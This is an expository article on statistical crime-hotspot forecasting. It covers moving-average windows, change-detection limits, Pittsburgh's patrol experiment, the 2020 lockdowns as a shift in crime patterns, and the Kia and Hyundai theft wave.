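If the window is 12 months, a chronic cell has 2 crimes a month and a new cell has 4, the delay is 12 × 2 / 4 = 6 months. The formula holds only if the new cell's rate is higher than the chronic cell's, since otherwise the new cell never overtakes it. The result is also an average, and random variation in monthly counts can make the actual delay shorter or longer.

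Most new hotspots last one month. With t = 1, the new cell would need more than aW crimes in that month, or 24 in this example, so a cell with 4 crimes falls far short of making the list. For a two-month run like the one in Squirrel Hill, a cell would need more than six times the chronic cell's robbery rate to overtake it before the robberies stopped.

### What a shorter window costs

By the formula, shortening the window from 12 months to one would cut the delay from six months to two weeks. But with so short a window, chance crimes can put quiet cells on the list, even if a cell needs two crimes to get on it.

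Take 5,000 quiet cells that average 0.1 crimes a month, with crimes arriving independently. The probability that a given cell records two or more in a month is

1 − exp(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) = 0.0047

which comes to about 23 cells every month, and mostly a different 23 each time. Suppose the city also has five real new hotspots with 4 crimes a month each. Four or five of them will record at least two crimes in a given month. A department that patrols every quiet-looking cell with two recent crimes would then have a list of about 28 places, of which more than 80 percent are flukes.

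Mohler (2014) points out in *Marked point process hotspot maps for homicide and gun crime prediction* that noise in short-window maps is especially a problem for rare crimes such as homicide. The table below compares two versions of the invented city. In the common-crime version, a chronic cell has 2 crimes a month, a new hotspot has 4 and a quiet cell has 0.1. In the rare-crime version, each rate is a tenth as high. A false entry is a quiet cell whose average over the window reaches the chronic cell's usual rate by chance.

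| Window | Delay before the new cell overtakes | False entries, common crime | False entries, rare crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 23 | 50 |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | fewer than 1 | 148 |
| 6 months | 3 months | fewer than 1 | 9 |
| 12 months | 6 months | fewer than 1 | 1 |

For the common crime, a three-month window is clearly better than a year because it removes nearly all the noise and cuts the delay to six weeks. For the rare crime, three months is the worst choice in the table, because a single crime is enough to put a cell on the list and three months catches more single crimes than a shorter window would. Only the 12-month window brings the false entries down to about one, and it takes six months to respond.

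Serious violence in Pittsburgh seems to be rare even in hotspots. In the patrol experiment that followed the model comparison, the control hotspots, which got no extra patrols, had 95 serious violent crimes in a year. If there were about 36 control cells at any time, to match the number of patrolled cells, each had roughly 0.22 crimes a month. The models ranked these cells among the worst places in the city. At such low rates, a 12-month window is a sensible choice, which helps explain why it beat nine more elaborate methods.

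### The least delay any detector can achieve

A moving average is a crude way to detect a change. Statisticians have better methods, and they have worked out how well any method can do. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) founded this theory, with quality control in factories as its main application. Detecting that a street corner has started to have more robberies is the same problem as detecting that a machine has started to make more defective parts.

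A detector here is any rule that uses a series of counts to decide when to raise an alarm. It can be slow to respond to a change, or it can raise false alarms. Delay is the average time from the change to the alarm, and γ is the average time until the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. A detector that raises alarms easily has a short delay but also a small γ, which means frequent false alarms.

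From here on, let a be the cell's own old rate and b its new one. If crimes arrive independently, the probability of N crimes in a month is exp(−a) × aᴺ / N! at the old rate, and the same with b at the new one. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

N × ln(b/a) − (b − a)

This is the evidence from one month's count for the new rate over the old. Each crime adds ln(b/a), and each month subtracts b − a. For a jump from 0.1 to 4 crimes a month, a crime adds 3.69 points and a month subtracts 3.9, so the points from a single stray burglary are gone within about four weeks.

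The standard detector, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total of this evidence, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold. A threshold of ln(γ) is high enough to keep the average time between false alarms at γ or longer. After the change, N averages b, so the total grows each month by an average of

I = b × ln(b/a) − b + a

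Dividing the threshold by this monthly gain gives the delay:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / [b × ln(b/a) − b + a]

Lorden proved that the fraction by which any detector can beat this shrinks to zero as γ goes to infinity. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, gives the general form of the result as ln(γ)/I, where I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart from data. The bracketed expression above is that divergence for crime counts.

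Lorden defined delay by the worst case, using the crime history and the timing of the change that make detection slowest. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the statistician Tze Leung Lai derived a matching limit for a definition that averages over histories, which a police department might reasonably care about more. The long delays therefore don't result from Lorden's use of the worst case. For a change in the rate of randomly arriving events, *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) cites a proof that CUSUM is the best possible detector.

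Suppose a city with 5,000 cells will accept one false alarm a year across the whole map. That is one per 60,000 cell-months, so γ = 60,000 and ln(γ) = 11.0.

| Old rate (crimes a month) | New rate | Evidence per month (I) | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10.86 | 1 month |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.09 | 10 months |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.40 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 | 57 months |

A fortyfold jump in a common crime takes about a month to detect, but the same jump in a crime a tenth as common takes ten months because there are fewer crimes to provide evidence of the change. A doubling from 0.5 to 1 takes nearly five years to detect, and the bar that caused it may have closed by then.

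These figures are approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms that become negligible only when γ is very large. The terms hardly matter for the jump from 0.1 to 4. For the rise from 0.5 to 1, including them reduces the delay from five years to about three and a half, which is still too slow to help plan next month's patrols. Other simplifications make detection look faster than it would be in practice. The formula assumes both rates are known in advance, but a real department has to estimate the old rate from sparse records and can only guess at the new one. Counting by the month also adds delay. A simple rule that raises an alarm at four crimes in one month would take an average of 1.8 months to detect the jump from 0.1 to 4, with one false alarm per 260,000 cell-months.

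Pittsburgh's police visited 36 cells every week anyway, so they could tolerate many more false alarms than one a year. But accepting ten times as many shortens the delays in the table by only about a fifth, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ.

For hotspots that last a month, average delay may be the wrong measure. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that for temporary changes in general, the probability of raising an alarm in time is what matters when an alarm after the change has ended is of little use. The four-crime rule has a 57 percent chance of catching the jump to 4 in its first month, but the alarm comes at the end of that month, when a typical temporary hotspot is over.

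### Evidence from neighbouring cells and minor crimes

The limit applies to a detector that uses one cell's counts of one kind of crime. A detector can do better with more counts, and Pittsburgh's researchers tried two ways of getting them from the same police records. They combined neighbouring cells, and they watched for minor crimes that tend to come before serious ones.

A scan statistic does the combining. The software draws circles of many sizes all over the map, and for each circle compares the number of recent crimes, C, with the number expected from past data, B. In the version for random counts, a circle with more crimes than expected scores

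C × ln(C/B) − C + B

This has the same form as the evidence formula, but uses a whole neighbourhood instead of a cell. The software then selects the highest-scoring circles and repeats the search on randomly generated data to estimate how high a score would arise by chance alone.

Suppose ten adjacent cells each go from 0.5 crimes a month to 1. Their total goes from 5 to 10, which provides ten times as much evidence each month as one cell would, and the approximate delay falls from 57 months to under six. (The real gain is smaller, because searching thousands of overlapping circles creates more chances for a false alarm.) But if only one of the ten cells has changed, the total goes from 5 to 5.5, and the evidence is an eighth of what that cell alone would have provided, because the other nine add only noise. Combining cells therefore speeds up detection of a gang conflict that spreads over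 several blocks but slows detection of a single bad corner. Adepeju and Evans (2018), in *Determining the optimal spatial and temporal thresholds that maximize the predictive accuracy*, found that raising the limit on the size of the area searched made scan forecasts less accurate. The limit on duration made no notable difference, particularly from 30 days upwards.

Neill and Gorr, in *Detecting and Preventing Emerging Epidemics of Crime*, borrowed the method from disease surveillance and applied it to Pittsburgh's records for the 1990s. They searched weekly counts in cells 1,000 feet on a side for clusters lasting one to four weeks. In 477 weeks, they detected 93 statistically significant clusters of violent crime, each after the violence had begun.

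They then tested whether minor crimes could give earlier warning. They ran the same search on leading indicators such as simple assault and disorderly conduct, took the 100 highest-scoring clusters, and checked whether violent clusters followed nearby one to three weeks later. Of the 93 violent clusters, 19 had such a warning, compared with 10.7 expected by chance. Of the 60 strongest, 18 had one, compared with 6.7 expected by chance.

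So minor crimes give some early warning, and more of it for the worst outbreaks. But the warnings were vague as a guide for patrols. Two clusters counted as "nearby" if their centres were within ten cells of each other, or nearly two miles. A circle with that radius covers about a fifth of Pittsburgh, which is why chance did so well. Even with this generous definition, 74 of the 93 violent clusters had no warning. Neill and Gorr also don't report how many of the 100 warnings were false alarms, which a commander would want to know before moving officers.

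### A year of patrols

In a 12-month crossover experiment in 2017 and 2018, Pittsburgh's police patrolled chronic and temporary hotspots. Areas took turns as treatment and control, which removed much of the influence of lasting differences between neighbourhoods. Fitzpatrick and colleagues counted serious violent crimes in the hotspots with extra patrols and in the control hotspots.

| Hotspots | Crimes without extra patrols | Crimes with extra patrols | Reduction |
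|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 80 | 61 | 19 (24%) |
| Temporary | 15 | 10 | 5 (33%) |
| All | 95 | 71 | 24 (25%) |

The overall result is fairly convincing. If patrols made no difference and the two groups were otherwise equal, a split at least as uneven as 95 to 71 would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time. The team's regression analysis, which makes fuller use of the data, found the overall reduction statistically significant. Foot patrols had a significant effect on crime, but car patrols had no measurable effect. Carnegie Mellon University's project summary also reports no evidence that crime moved to other areas, and only four arrests in 20,000 hotspot patrols.

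The result for temporary hotspots is much weaker. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would happen by chance about 42 percent of the time. The larger percentage reduction is therefore no reason to think that patrols work better in temporary hotspots than in chronic ones, or that they work there at all. An experiment would need about 116 crimes in the control group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction of one third. At 15 a year, that would take nearly eight years.

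People who repeat these figures tend to leave out this uncertainty. Carnegie Mellon's summary gives the reductions as 34 percent in temporary hotspots and 24 percent in chronic ones. The 34 percent reflects a difference of five crimes, but Route Fifty (2020), in an article on the project's end, presented it as the main result for the whole programme. It reported the figure as the drop in areas identified as hotspots, without the word "temporary".

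The experiment compared patrolled hotspots with unpatrolled ones, and the models had chosen both, so even a solid reduction would not have shown how good the forecasts were. The 15 crimes in the control group are more informative about the forecasts, because they show how much violence occurred in the temporary hotspots when police did not step in.

### The case for sticking with chronic hotspots

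Chronic hotspots accounted for 80 of the 95 crimes in the control group, and temporary hotspots for only 15. Even if patrols had prevented every crime in the temporary hotspots, they would have prevented fewer than the 19 that ordinary patrols apparently prevented in the chronic ones. One could therefore object to the argument above that the moving average kept choosing the same places because they were the right places, and that a department with few officers to spare should follow it.

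Sending the first patrol to the places the model keeps choosing seems correct. Missing a new hotspot is a failure of the forecast, but it can do little harm, and sending patrols to every flare-up could easily do more by leaving the worst corners uncovered.

Temporary hotspots may still contain a lot of crime. The 15 crimes happened in the places the network picked, and it may have missed most of the real flare-ups. Poor forecasts and unimportant hotspots would both produce a low number, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Gorr and Lee, by contrast, could look back through 21 years of records and find temporary hotspots after the event. They found that these accounted for a growing share of serious violence over the period, while the share in chronic hotspots shrank. They estimated that a programme covering both kinds could cut the city's serious violence by roughly 10 to 20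 percent. They made that projection years before the patrol experiment, and it depends on police being able to forecast the flare-ups in time.

Police also rarely have to choose only chronic or only temporary hotspots. The first few chronic cells on a list have far more violence than the thirtieth, so patrolling each extra cell covers less crime. Computer experiments on Pittsburgh's records from 2000 to 2010 suggest that, once the hottest chronic areas have patrols, adding temporary hotspots exposes more crime to prevention than adding more chronic areas does. The combined programme's loss of 1.5 percentage points is consistent with this, since one would expect such a loss if the temporary hotspots had replaced the weakest chronic ones.

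Officers already know the chronic hotspots, so they learn little from a list that is 70 percent permanent. Carnegie Mellon presents the temporary forecasts as a way to find high-crime places "that the police may have been unaware of". If a department buys a forecaster for that purpose, the forecaster's score on total crime captured is a poor measure of whether the purchase was worthwhile.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues also wanted to vary the list for fairness. A fixed list puts the same neighbourhoods under extra patrol year after year, and the temporary forecasts were partly meant to spread some of the patrols more widely. Carnegie Mellon nevertheless stopped sharing data with the police in December 2019. Route Fifty reports that in June 2020 Mayor Bill Peduto confirmed that the city would not restart the programme, citing the potential of predictive policing to worsen racial inequities, and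 suggested that some hotspots might need a social worker more than a police officer. The city council later passed limits on predictive policing with no votes against, according to Davidson, in *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh*, although one councilman who voted for the bill dismissed it as "window dressing".

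## The 2020 lockdowns: a sudden change in daily life

In March 2020, as Los Angeles closed its bars, gyms and cinemas, Campedelli, Aziani and Favarin warned in *Exploring the Effect of 2019-nCoV Containment Policies on Crime* (2020) that predictive policing software could suddenly become of little help. Police departments had built their models on millions of past observations, which might be a poor guide if the lockdown changed the pattern of crime as well as the amount.

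Campedelli and colleagues could not test their warning with their own data, because they compared daily totals for the whole city with forecasts based on the previous three years. Such totals don't show where crime happened, which is what a patrol list depends on. By 28 March, shoplifting was 31 percent below forecast, theft 24 percent, robbery 21 percent and all crime together about 15 percent. Car theft had hardly changed. The researchers also saw little reason to think that crime would stop clustering. That fits with their warning, because crime can stay just as concentrated while moving to other streets.

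### Offenders, targets and guardians

The main reason to expect such a move is routine activity theory, which the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979. According to the theory, a crime needs a motivated offender and a suitable target in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. A guardian is anyone whose presence can prevent the crime, such as a shop assistant, a neighbour or a resident who is at home. Where all three are depends mostly on work, shopping and leisure. In ordinary years those routines change slowly, which helps explain why last year's crime map usually predicts this year's well.

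A lockdown changed all three at once. In Britain, the number of people around shops, leisure venues, workplaces and stations fell by 60 to 70 percent early in the pandemic, according to mobile phone data in *Post-pandemic crime trends in England and Wales* (Seyidoglu, Farrell and colleagues, 2024). Pickpockets had fewer crowds to steal from, and burglars had fewer empty homes to target. Closed shops no longer had the staff and customers who would have noticed a break-in.

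So the theory predicts that some crimes fall and others move. *The spatial dynamics of commercial burglary during the COVID-19 lockdown* (Riddell and Yim, 2024) cites figures by Abrams for 25 American cities, where home burglaries fell by 23.5 percent and other burglaries rose by 37.8 percent. The Los Angeles data combined the two kinds, which may be why Campedelli and colleagues found no clear change in burglary. Riddell and Yim also cite an early study of 879 small areas of Detroit, in which burglary seemed to shift from mainly residential areas to areas with both homes and businesses.

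### Less crime, or crime somewhere else

One week into Britain's first lockdown, recorded crime in Lancashire was 40 percent below its four-year average, Spinney (2020) reports in *The great opportunity*. Senior officers had mostly expected a surge. Would a forecaster trained on the old records have failed there? The 40 percent alone can't settle it. Write the expected number of crimes in cell i as

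λᵢ = V × sᵢ

where V is the total for the whole city and sᵢ is the cell's share of it. A volume shift is a change in V, and a location shift is a change in the shares. The invented city below has a 40 percent fall in both cases.

| Cell | Before | Volume shift | Location shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar street | 40 | 24 | 6 |
| Shopping street | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Housing block | 20 | 12 | 24 |
| Warehouses | 10 | 6 | 18 |
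| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Hit rate of the old top two | 70% | 70% | 30% |

Both are concept shifts, since the same crime history now leads to a different number of crimes. A model that forecasts counts would be wrong under either shift, for example by predicting 100 crimes where there are 60. But a department that only uses the ranking of cells would not be affected by the volume shift, because multiplying every cell's count by 0.6 doesn't change their order.

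In practice, the distinction is less clear because different types of crime fall by different amounts. Suppose a shopping street has 10 shopliftings and 2 assaults a month, and a housing block has 1 shoplifting and 9 assaults. The shopping street ranks first, by 12 crimes to 10. If shoplifting falls by 31 percent everywhere, as it did in Los Angeles, and assaults stay level, the housing block ranks first, by 9.7 to 8.9. A model that ranks cells by past total crime now has them in the wrong order, even though neither kind of crime has moved.

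Something like this seems to have happened in Chicago. Moews grouped reports of serious crimes from 2001 to 2022 into hotspots and followed the share of each crime type within them. The pandemic changed the mix notably, and the change depended on an area's main use. A business and entertainment district such as the downtown Loop had far more daily activity to lose than a residential district. This result is a reason to forecast crime types separately, but it doesn't show how many places moved up or down the ranking.

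### Evidence that hotspots moved

Commercial burglary in San Francisco is the clearest case of a crime that spread out. Riddell and Yim divided the city into cells 360 metres on a side and compared each cell's share of the burglaries before and after the stay-at-home order of 17 March 2020, which lasted until June 2021. The worst cell before the order, in the Union Square shopping district, went from 37 burglaries per 120 days to 16, and its share fell from 9.2 to 5.5 percent. An adjacent cell went from 13 to 18. Some cells in outlying neighbourhoods, such as Inner Richmond and Excelsior, went from 1 to 4.

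After a correction for multiple tests, 19 of 655 cells had a statistically significant change in share. Most of the cells with substantial changes were in areas that mix homes and businesses. Riddell and Yim suggest that these areas lost their staff and customers, while Union Square's department stores boarded up their windows and the police sent extra patrols. The researchers had no data on people's movements, so this explanation is conjecture.

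A bigger weakness of the comparison is that its "before" period runs from January 2003 to March 2020. The published shares imply an average of about 400 commercial burglaries per 120 days in that period and about 290 afterwards, yet the city had more of them during the lockdown than in 2018 and 2019. The 17-year average therefore reflects a time when burglaries were much more common, and some of the movement away from Union Square may have happened long before the pandemic. A forecaster with a 12-month window would already have adjusted to that earlier movement. The old map would also still have been of some use, since the Union Square cell had 5.5 percent of the burglaries, more than twice the share of the Hayes Valley cell that was among the biggest gainers.

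The turnover looks larger in Cincinnati. Pearson (2025), in *Hot spot stability and change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied assault, robbery, theft, burglary and car theft by street segment. More than 40 percent of the assault and theft hotspots of 2018 and 2019 remained hotspots during the pandemic. But new segments made up 40 to 70 percent of all hotspots in 2020 and 2021. For assault, robbery and car theft, fewer than 10 percent of segments accounted for the change in the citywide trend.

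A patrol list based on past records can miss half of the hotspots even in ordinary years, because hotspots come and go partly by chance. In an invented city, 1,000 middling streets average 2 robberies every two years and 100 bad streets average 8. The robberies occur independently, and these averages never change. If a hotspot is any street with 4 or more robberies in a two-year period, about 143 middling streets and 96 bad ones will qualify each period. Only about 112 of those 239 hotspots will qualify again in the next period, so 53 percent of the next period's hotspots will be new.

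This shows that turnover of 40 to 70 percent is possible with no shift at all. It doesn't show that Cincinnati's hotspots didn't move, because real turnover depends on how common the crime is and where the cut-off lies. To attribute the city's turnover to the pandemic, one would need to compare it with the turnover between two ordinary periods, such as 2016–17 and 2018–19. The finding that few segments drove the trend has a similar problem, since most segments have no robberies in a typical year and can't contribute to a fall.

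### Evidence that hotspots stayed

In Antwerp, the locations of emergency calls barely changed during the lockdown. *The impact of strict measures as a result of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Dewinter, Vandeviver and colleagues, 2021) assigned every call that led to a police dispatch to one of 31,156 street segments. There were 48,384 incidents in the first half of 2019 and 47,682 in the first half of 2020. Even in the strictest phase, from 18 March to 3 May, there were only 7 percent fewer incidents than a year earlier. The busiest segment in both years was near the central station, where incidents rose from 260 to 316. The spatial pattern showed no statistically significant change before, during or after the lockdown.

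The types of incidents police handled did change. Incidents involving social gatherings rose from 10 to 903, because gatherings were now illegal. Family disputes with violence, which had never ranked above ninth in 2019, became the third most common type of incident. The map of calls can therefore stay stable while the mix of crimes changes a good deal. Forecasting thefts or domestic violence separately that spring might have been much harder than the combined map suggests.

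The test was also weak on quiet streets. In the strictest phase there was about one incident for every three street segments, and a rise from one incident to five on a segment would not have counted as significant. The Antwerp results are good evidence that busy places stayed busy, but the test could have missed emerging hotspots, which start on these quiet streets.

Shootings are the strongest case of a crime that changed in volume but not in place. They roughly doubled in Buffalo, New York, after the pandemic began. *The impact of COVID-19 on the spatial distribution of shooting violence* (Drake, Wheeler and colleagues, 2022) used ten years of data and found no cell whose share of shootings had changed significantly. The increase seemed to be proportional across the city. On his website, Wheeler gives the example of one neighbourhood going from 100 crimes to 200 and another from 1 to 2.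 The first bears nearly all of the added harm, but the ranking doesn't change. He reports a similar result for New York City and concludes that police departments don't need to change their target areas very often.

The cells in Buffalo were 1,500 feet on a side, so each covered the area of nine typical patrol cells. If shootings moved from one corner to another three blocks away, the study would often have recorded no change. Shootings are also rare enough that only a large change in a single cell would be statistically significant.

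Results from three larger cities are more mixed. In *Association between race, shooting hot spots, and the surge in gun violence*, MacDonald, Mohler and Brantingham ranked census block groups (small residential areas) by their shootings in 2016–2019 and called the top 10% hotspots. The table shows what happened in those hotspots in 2020 and 2021. The third column is a rough calculation from the study's counts.

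| City | Old hotspots' share of shootings, 2016–19 | Their share of the increase | Their share of shootings, 2020–21 | Hotspots that overlap between periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 44% | 36% | about 41% | 51% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 55% | about 52% | 54% |
| New York | 66% | 47% | about 59% | 64% |

MacDonald and colleagues emphasise how much of the increase fell on a small fraction of places, and they argue for concentrating prevention there. That is fair, since a tenth of the block groups took a third to a half of it. But if shootings had risen by the same percentage everywhere, the first two columns would match. In New York, the old hotspots' share of the increase was well below their earlier share of shootings, so the increase was more spread out than the shootings before it. Some of that is probably a selection effect. A few block groups made the top tenth because of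 an unlucky run, and they would have dropped back in any case. (Mohler and Brantingham were directors of Geolitica, the former PredPol, and so had a commercial interest in policing by place.)

The third column matters most to a forecaster. A police department that had kept its 2019 list through the worst rise in shootings in years would have covered 3 percentage points less of the shootings in Philadelphia, 7 points less in New York and slightly more in Los Angeles. Yet between a third and a half of the block groups on the list would no longer have belonged there. This can happen because the most violent places stay on the list and account for much of the violence, while places near the cut-off move on and off it.

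The contrast between shootings and commercial burglary fits routine activity theory reasonably well. A break-in depends on whether anyone is in or near the shop, and the lockdown suddenly changed that. Many shootings arise from disputes between people who live near each other, and a stay-at-home order doesn't move them to another neighbourhood. But the studies also differ in cell size, baseline and statistical power, so the type of crime may not explain the whole contrast.

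### Forecasts scored before and during the pandemic

All of this evidence is indirect because it shows how crime moved, not how accurately any model predicted it. Few studies have scored forecasts from both periods.

One is a master's thesis from the National College of Ireland. McMorrow (2022), in *Spatiotemporal forecasts of London's crime hotspots*, divided London into 1,583 squares of about one square kilometre and forecast a year of crime at a time. The thesis uses the prediction accuracy index:

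PAI = (share of crimes captured) / (share of the area flagged)

Choosing squares at random gives an index of about 1. The best model scored 2.84 before the pandemic and 2.97 during it. If the model flagged a fifth of the squares, as its definition of a hotspot implies, it captured about 57 percent of crime before the pandemic and 59 percent during it. A change in the total volume of crime does not by itself affect the index, which is the share of crime captured divided by the share of squares flagged.

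So the model lost no accuracy, but it used data on nearby shops, restaurants, nightlife and other venues as well as crime records. McMorrow reports that it beat the best model without venue data by 11 percent before the pandemic and by 22 percent during it, which implies that the crime-only model scored roughly 2.56 before and 2.43 during. The crime-only score thus fell by about 5 percent, while the score with venue data rose by about 5 percent. One would expect a difference in this direction if records alone had become a worse guide, but it is small and comes from a single city.

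The test was also easy. A square kilometre holds about 43 patrol cells, so burglars could have moved from one high street to another half a mile away without affecting the score. A yearly total also combines the spring 2020 lockdown with a summer when the British government was subsidising restaurant meals, so a forecaster could have failed badly for eight weeks and still scored well.

The other study found a small loss. In *Analysing the influence of the pandemic on crime patterns in North Macedonia*, Dedinec, Filiposka and Mishev collected the police's daily bulletins from 2011 to 2021 and forecast whether a violent crime would occur in a given place on a given day. They counted weapons and drug offences as violent crimes. The model's inputs were the location and the numbers of recent crimes of each type. When the model flagged 38 percent of the areas, it caught 94 percent of violent crimes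 before the pandemic and 90 percent during it. To catch 94 percent during the pandemic, it had to flag 46 percent of the areas.

However, Dedinec and colleagues trained a separate model for each period, so their result shows that crime was somewhat harder to predict in 2020 and 2021 even for a model trained on those years. It does not show how a model from 2019 would have performed, which was the question Campedelli and colleagues had raised. The pandemic model also had two years of training records instead of nine, which could by itself explain the loss. Location was the most important input before the pandemic, but during it the most important was the number of non-violent, non-property incidents over the past 120 days. This change is one hint that the old model would have performed poorly.

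Neither study tested the daily or weekly forecasts of a pre-lockdown, records-only model through the spring of 2020. Such a test would not be hard to run, since many cities publish their crime records. A researcher could fit a model to the data up to February 2020, flag the same share of the city each week, and compare the hit rate for April with that of the previous April, both overall and for cells with little recorded crime. Without such a test, the March 2020 warning remains plausible but largely unproven.

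### After the lockdowns

Reopening can cause a second error. Suppose a bar street has 3 crimes a month and a nearby housing block has a steady 2.5. The bars close for three months and crime on their street falls to zero, then returns to 3 a month when they reopen. A 12-month moving average changes as follows.

| Time | Actual crimes a month, bar street | Moving average, bar street | Ranked first |
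|---|---|---|---|
| Before closure | 3 | 3.00 | Bar street |
| After one month closed | 0 | 2.75 | Bar street |
| After two months closed | 0 | 2.50 | Tie |
| After three months closed | 0 | 2.25 | Housing block |
| One to nine months after reopening | 3 | 2.25 | Housing block |
| Ten months after reopening | 3 | 2.50 | Tie |
| Eleven months after reopening | 3 | 2.75 | Bar street |

The model keeps recommending patrols on the empty street for most of the closure, then stops just as the drinkers return and takes nearly a year to start again. An analyst could avoid the mistaken withdrawal by excluding the closure from the training data, but someone would have to give the software the start and end dates.

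Some changes in crime outlasted the lockdowns. Seyidoglu and colleagues used five years of police records up to February 2020 to forecast monthly crime in England and Wales as if there had been no pandemic, using ARIMA, a method that extends past trends and seasonal patterns. They compared the forecasts with recorded crime up to August 2023, 18 months after the last restrictions ended. In the final six months, vehicle crime was 29 percent below forecast, violence and sexual offences 27 percent, theft from the person 22 percent, burglary 20 percent and robbery 16 percent. Shoplifting had reached 20 percent above forecast by August 2023.

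Seyidoglu and colleagues attribute the lasting shortfalls mainly to working from home. About 12 percent of British adults did so in 2019, 49 percent in the first half of 2020 and still 40 percent in early 2023. More people are home during the day to deter burglars, and fewer commuters pass through stations, where thieves could target them. The explanation fits burglary and theft from the person well, but it is less obvious why working from home would reduce violence by more than a quarter.

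The shortfalls may be partly due to the forecasts, which extend the pre-pandemic trend for three and a half years. If a crime had been rising by 8 percent a year and levelled off in 2020, it would be 24 percent below forecast by the end of that period without having fallen. The forecasts also become less certain with each month. The shortfalls are therefore better evidence that the old trends ended than of how much the pandemic reduced crime.

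The series covers national totals, so it can't show whether crime moved between streets. But shoplifting happens in shops and burglary mostly in homes, so a rise in shoplifting and a shortfall in burglary would increase the high street's share of total crime. A 12-month moving average handles a lasting change like this better than it handles a three-month closure, because it catches up within a year.

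## The Kia and Hyundai thefts: a cause the records had never contained

Thieves stole 551 Kias and Hyundais in Chicago in the first half of 2022 and 6,250 in the second half, according to USAFacts' *Car thefts are rising. Is a TikTok challenge to blame?* (2023). The cars and streets were much the same, but many more people now knew how to start these cars without a key.

The rise in Kia and Hyundai thefts reached different cities at different times, and a department that looked only at its own past thefts could not have predicted it. With lockdowns, police departments knew the start date.

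### How the thefts spread

An immobilizer is an electronic device that lets an engine start only when the right key is close by. For the 2015 model year, immobilizers were standard on 96 percent of other manufacturers' vehicle series but only 26 percent of Hyundai and Kia series. These figures come from *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021), a bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that collects American insurance data. Vice's technology site Motherboard reports that about nine million cars built between 2011 and 2021 are vulnerable. Canadian law requires immobilizers, and both companies fit them there.

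For years the missing part made little difference. In 2019, 2015–19 Kias and Hyundais had nearly the same rate of theft claims as other makes of the same age. Thefts began to climb in Milwaukee in November 2020. Kias and Hyundais made up 6 percent of the city's stolen vehicles in 2019 and 71 percent by April 2021. Local teenagers filmed themselves stealing the cars and joyriding in them, and in June 2022 the videos suddenly became popular across the country.

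Chicago is 90 miles from Milwaukee, yet its thefts of these cars did not start to rise until that summer, almost a year after Milwaukee's had peaked. Kias and Hyundais had been 6 to 8 percent of Chicago's stolen cars, but their share reached 25 percent in July and 48 percent in November. In Atlanta, their share rose from 6 to 64 percent in the year to May 2023. San Diego had only a couple of dozen extra thefts a month at first, and neither the police nor the journalists who collected the figures could say why.

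The best evidence that the videos caused the national wave comes from *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024), which compared thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other cars in 60 large cities. The two series moved in parallel until June 2022. Over the next 15 months, Kia and Hyundai thefts rose by more than 600 percent relative to the others, or about 64,000 additional stolen cars. The study excluded Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles, where these thefts had risen earlier. Cities with more Facebook friendships linking them to Milwaukee had 55 percent more Kia and Hyundai thefts. So the risk spread partly through social ties between cities, which crime records don't include.

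### Two streets with the same record

Suppose two streets each have 200 parked cars and have each averaged 2 car thefts a year. That is 10 thefts per 1,000 cars, close to the median for Los Angeles neighbourhoods in Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft*. The expected number of thefts on a street is

E = v × r₁ + (n − v) × r₀

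where n is the number of parked cars, v is the number of vulnerable ones, r₁ is the yearly risk to a vulnerable car and r₀ is the risk to any other car. Before the wave, both risks are 0.01, so v has no effect on the result. Then the videos arrive and r₁ rises to 0.07, a sevenfold increase in line with Rollins's estimate.

| | Street A | Street B |
|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | 200 | 200 |
| Vulnerable cars | 10 | 60 |
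| Thefts a year before the wave | 2 | 2 |
| Records-only forecast as the wave begins | 2 | 2 |
| Expected thefts a year during the wave | 2.6 | 5.6 |

This is concept shift, because the same theft history now leads to a different number of thefts. A records-only model has no basis for ranking B above A, since a table of past theft locations doesn't show which car models people park there.

Police reports of stolen cars usually give the make and model, which is how journalists could count the Kias. A records-only model discards that detail. Even if the model used it, the records would show only which cars thieves had taken, not how many similar cars were still parked on each street.

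A list of vulnerable cars would not have turned this concept shift into covariate shift, as the list of liquor licences did in the nightlife example. Even with the exact value of v for every street, a model trained on data up to 2019 would have given it almost no weight, because a missing immobilizer barely affected the risk then. The only warning was in older cases. HLDI had found years earlier that thefts fell when manufacturers added immobilizers, and that thieves sometimes sought out older Honda Civics and Accords without them. Someone who knew that history might reasonably have worried about nine million cars without immobilizers.

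Once the wave starts, the list becomes valuable because the city has to estimate only one new number, r₁, and can use thefts from everywhere to do so. It can then use r₁ and v to raise the forecast for street B before anyone steals a car there. Without v, it would have to wait for each street to build up its own record. By the delay formula from the Pittsburgh discussion, with the same threshold, detecting the change from B's thefts alone would take about five years, while detecting a doubling from a citywide count of stolen Kias and Hyundais in Chicago would take under two weeks.

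### Thefts per insured car

Insurers already had a denominator. They measure theft by claim frequency:

claim frequency = 1,000 × claims / insured vehicle years

One insured vehicle year is one car insured for a year, or two cars insured for six months each. This denominator measures exposure, meaning how many cars thieves could have stolen and for how long. IIHS's *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* (2022) explains that it is used because common vehicles get stolen more often, all else being equal. A list of the most stolen models therefore tends to include popular pickups, even if each truck is fairly unlikely to be stolen.

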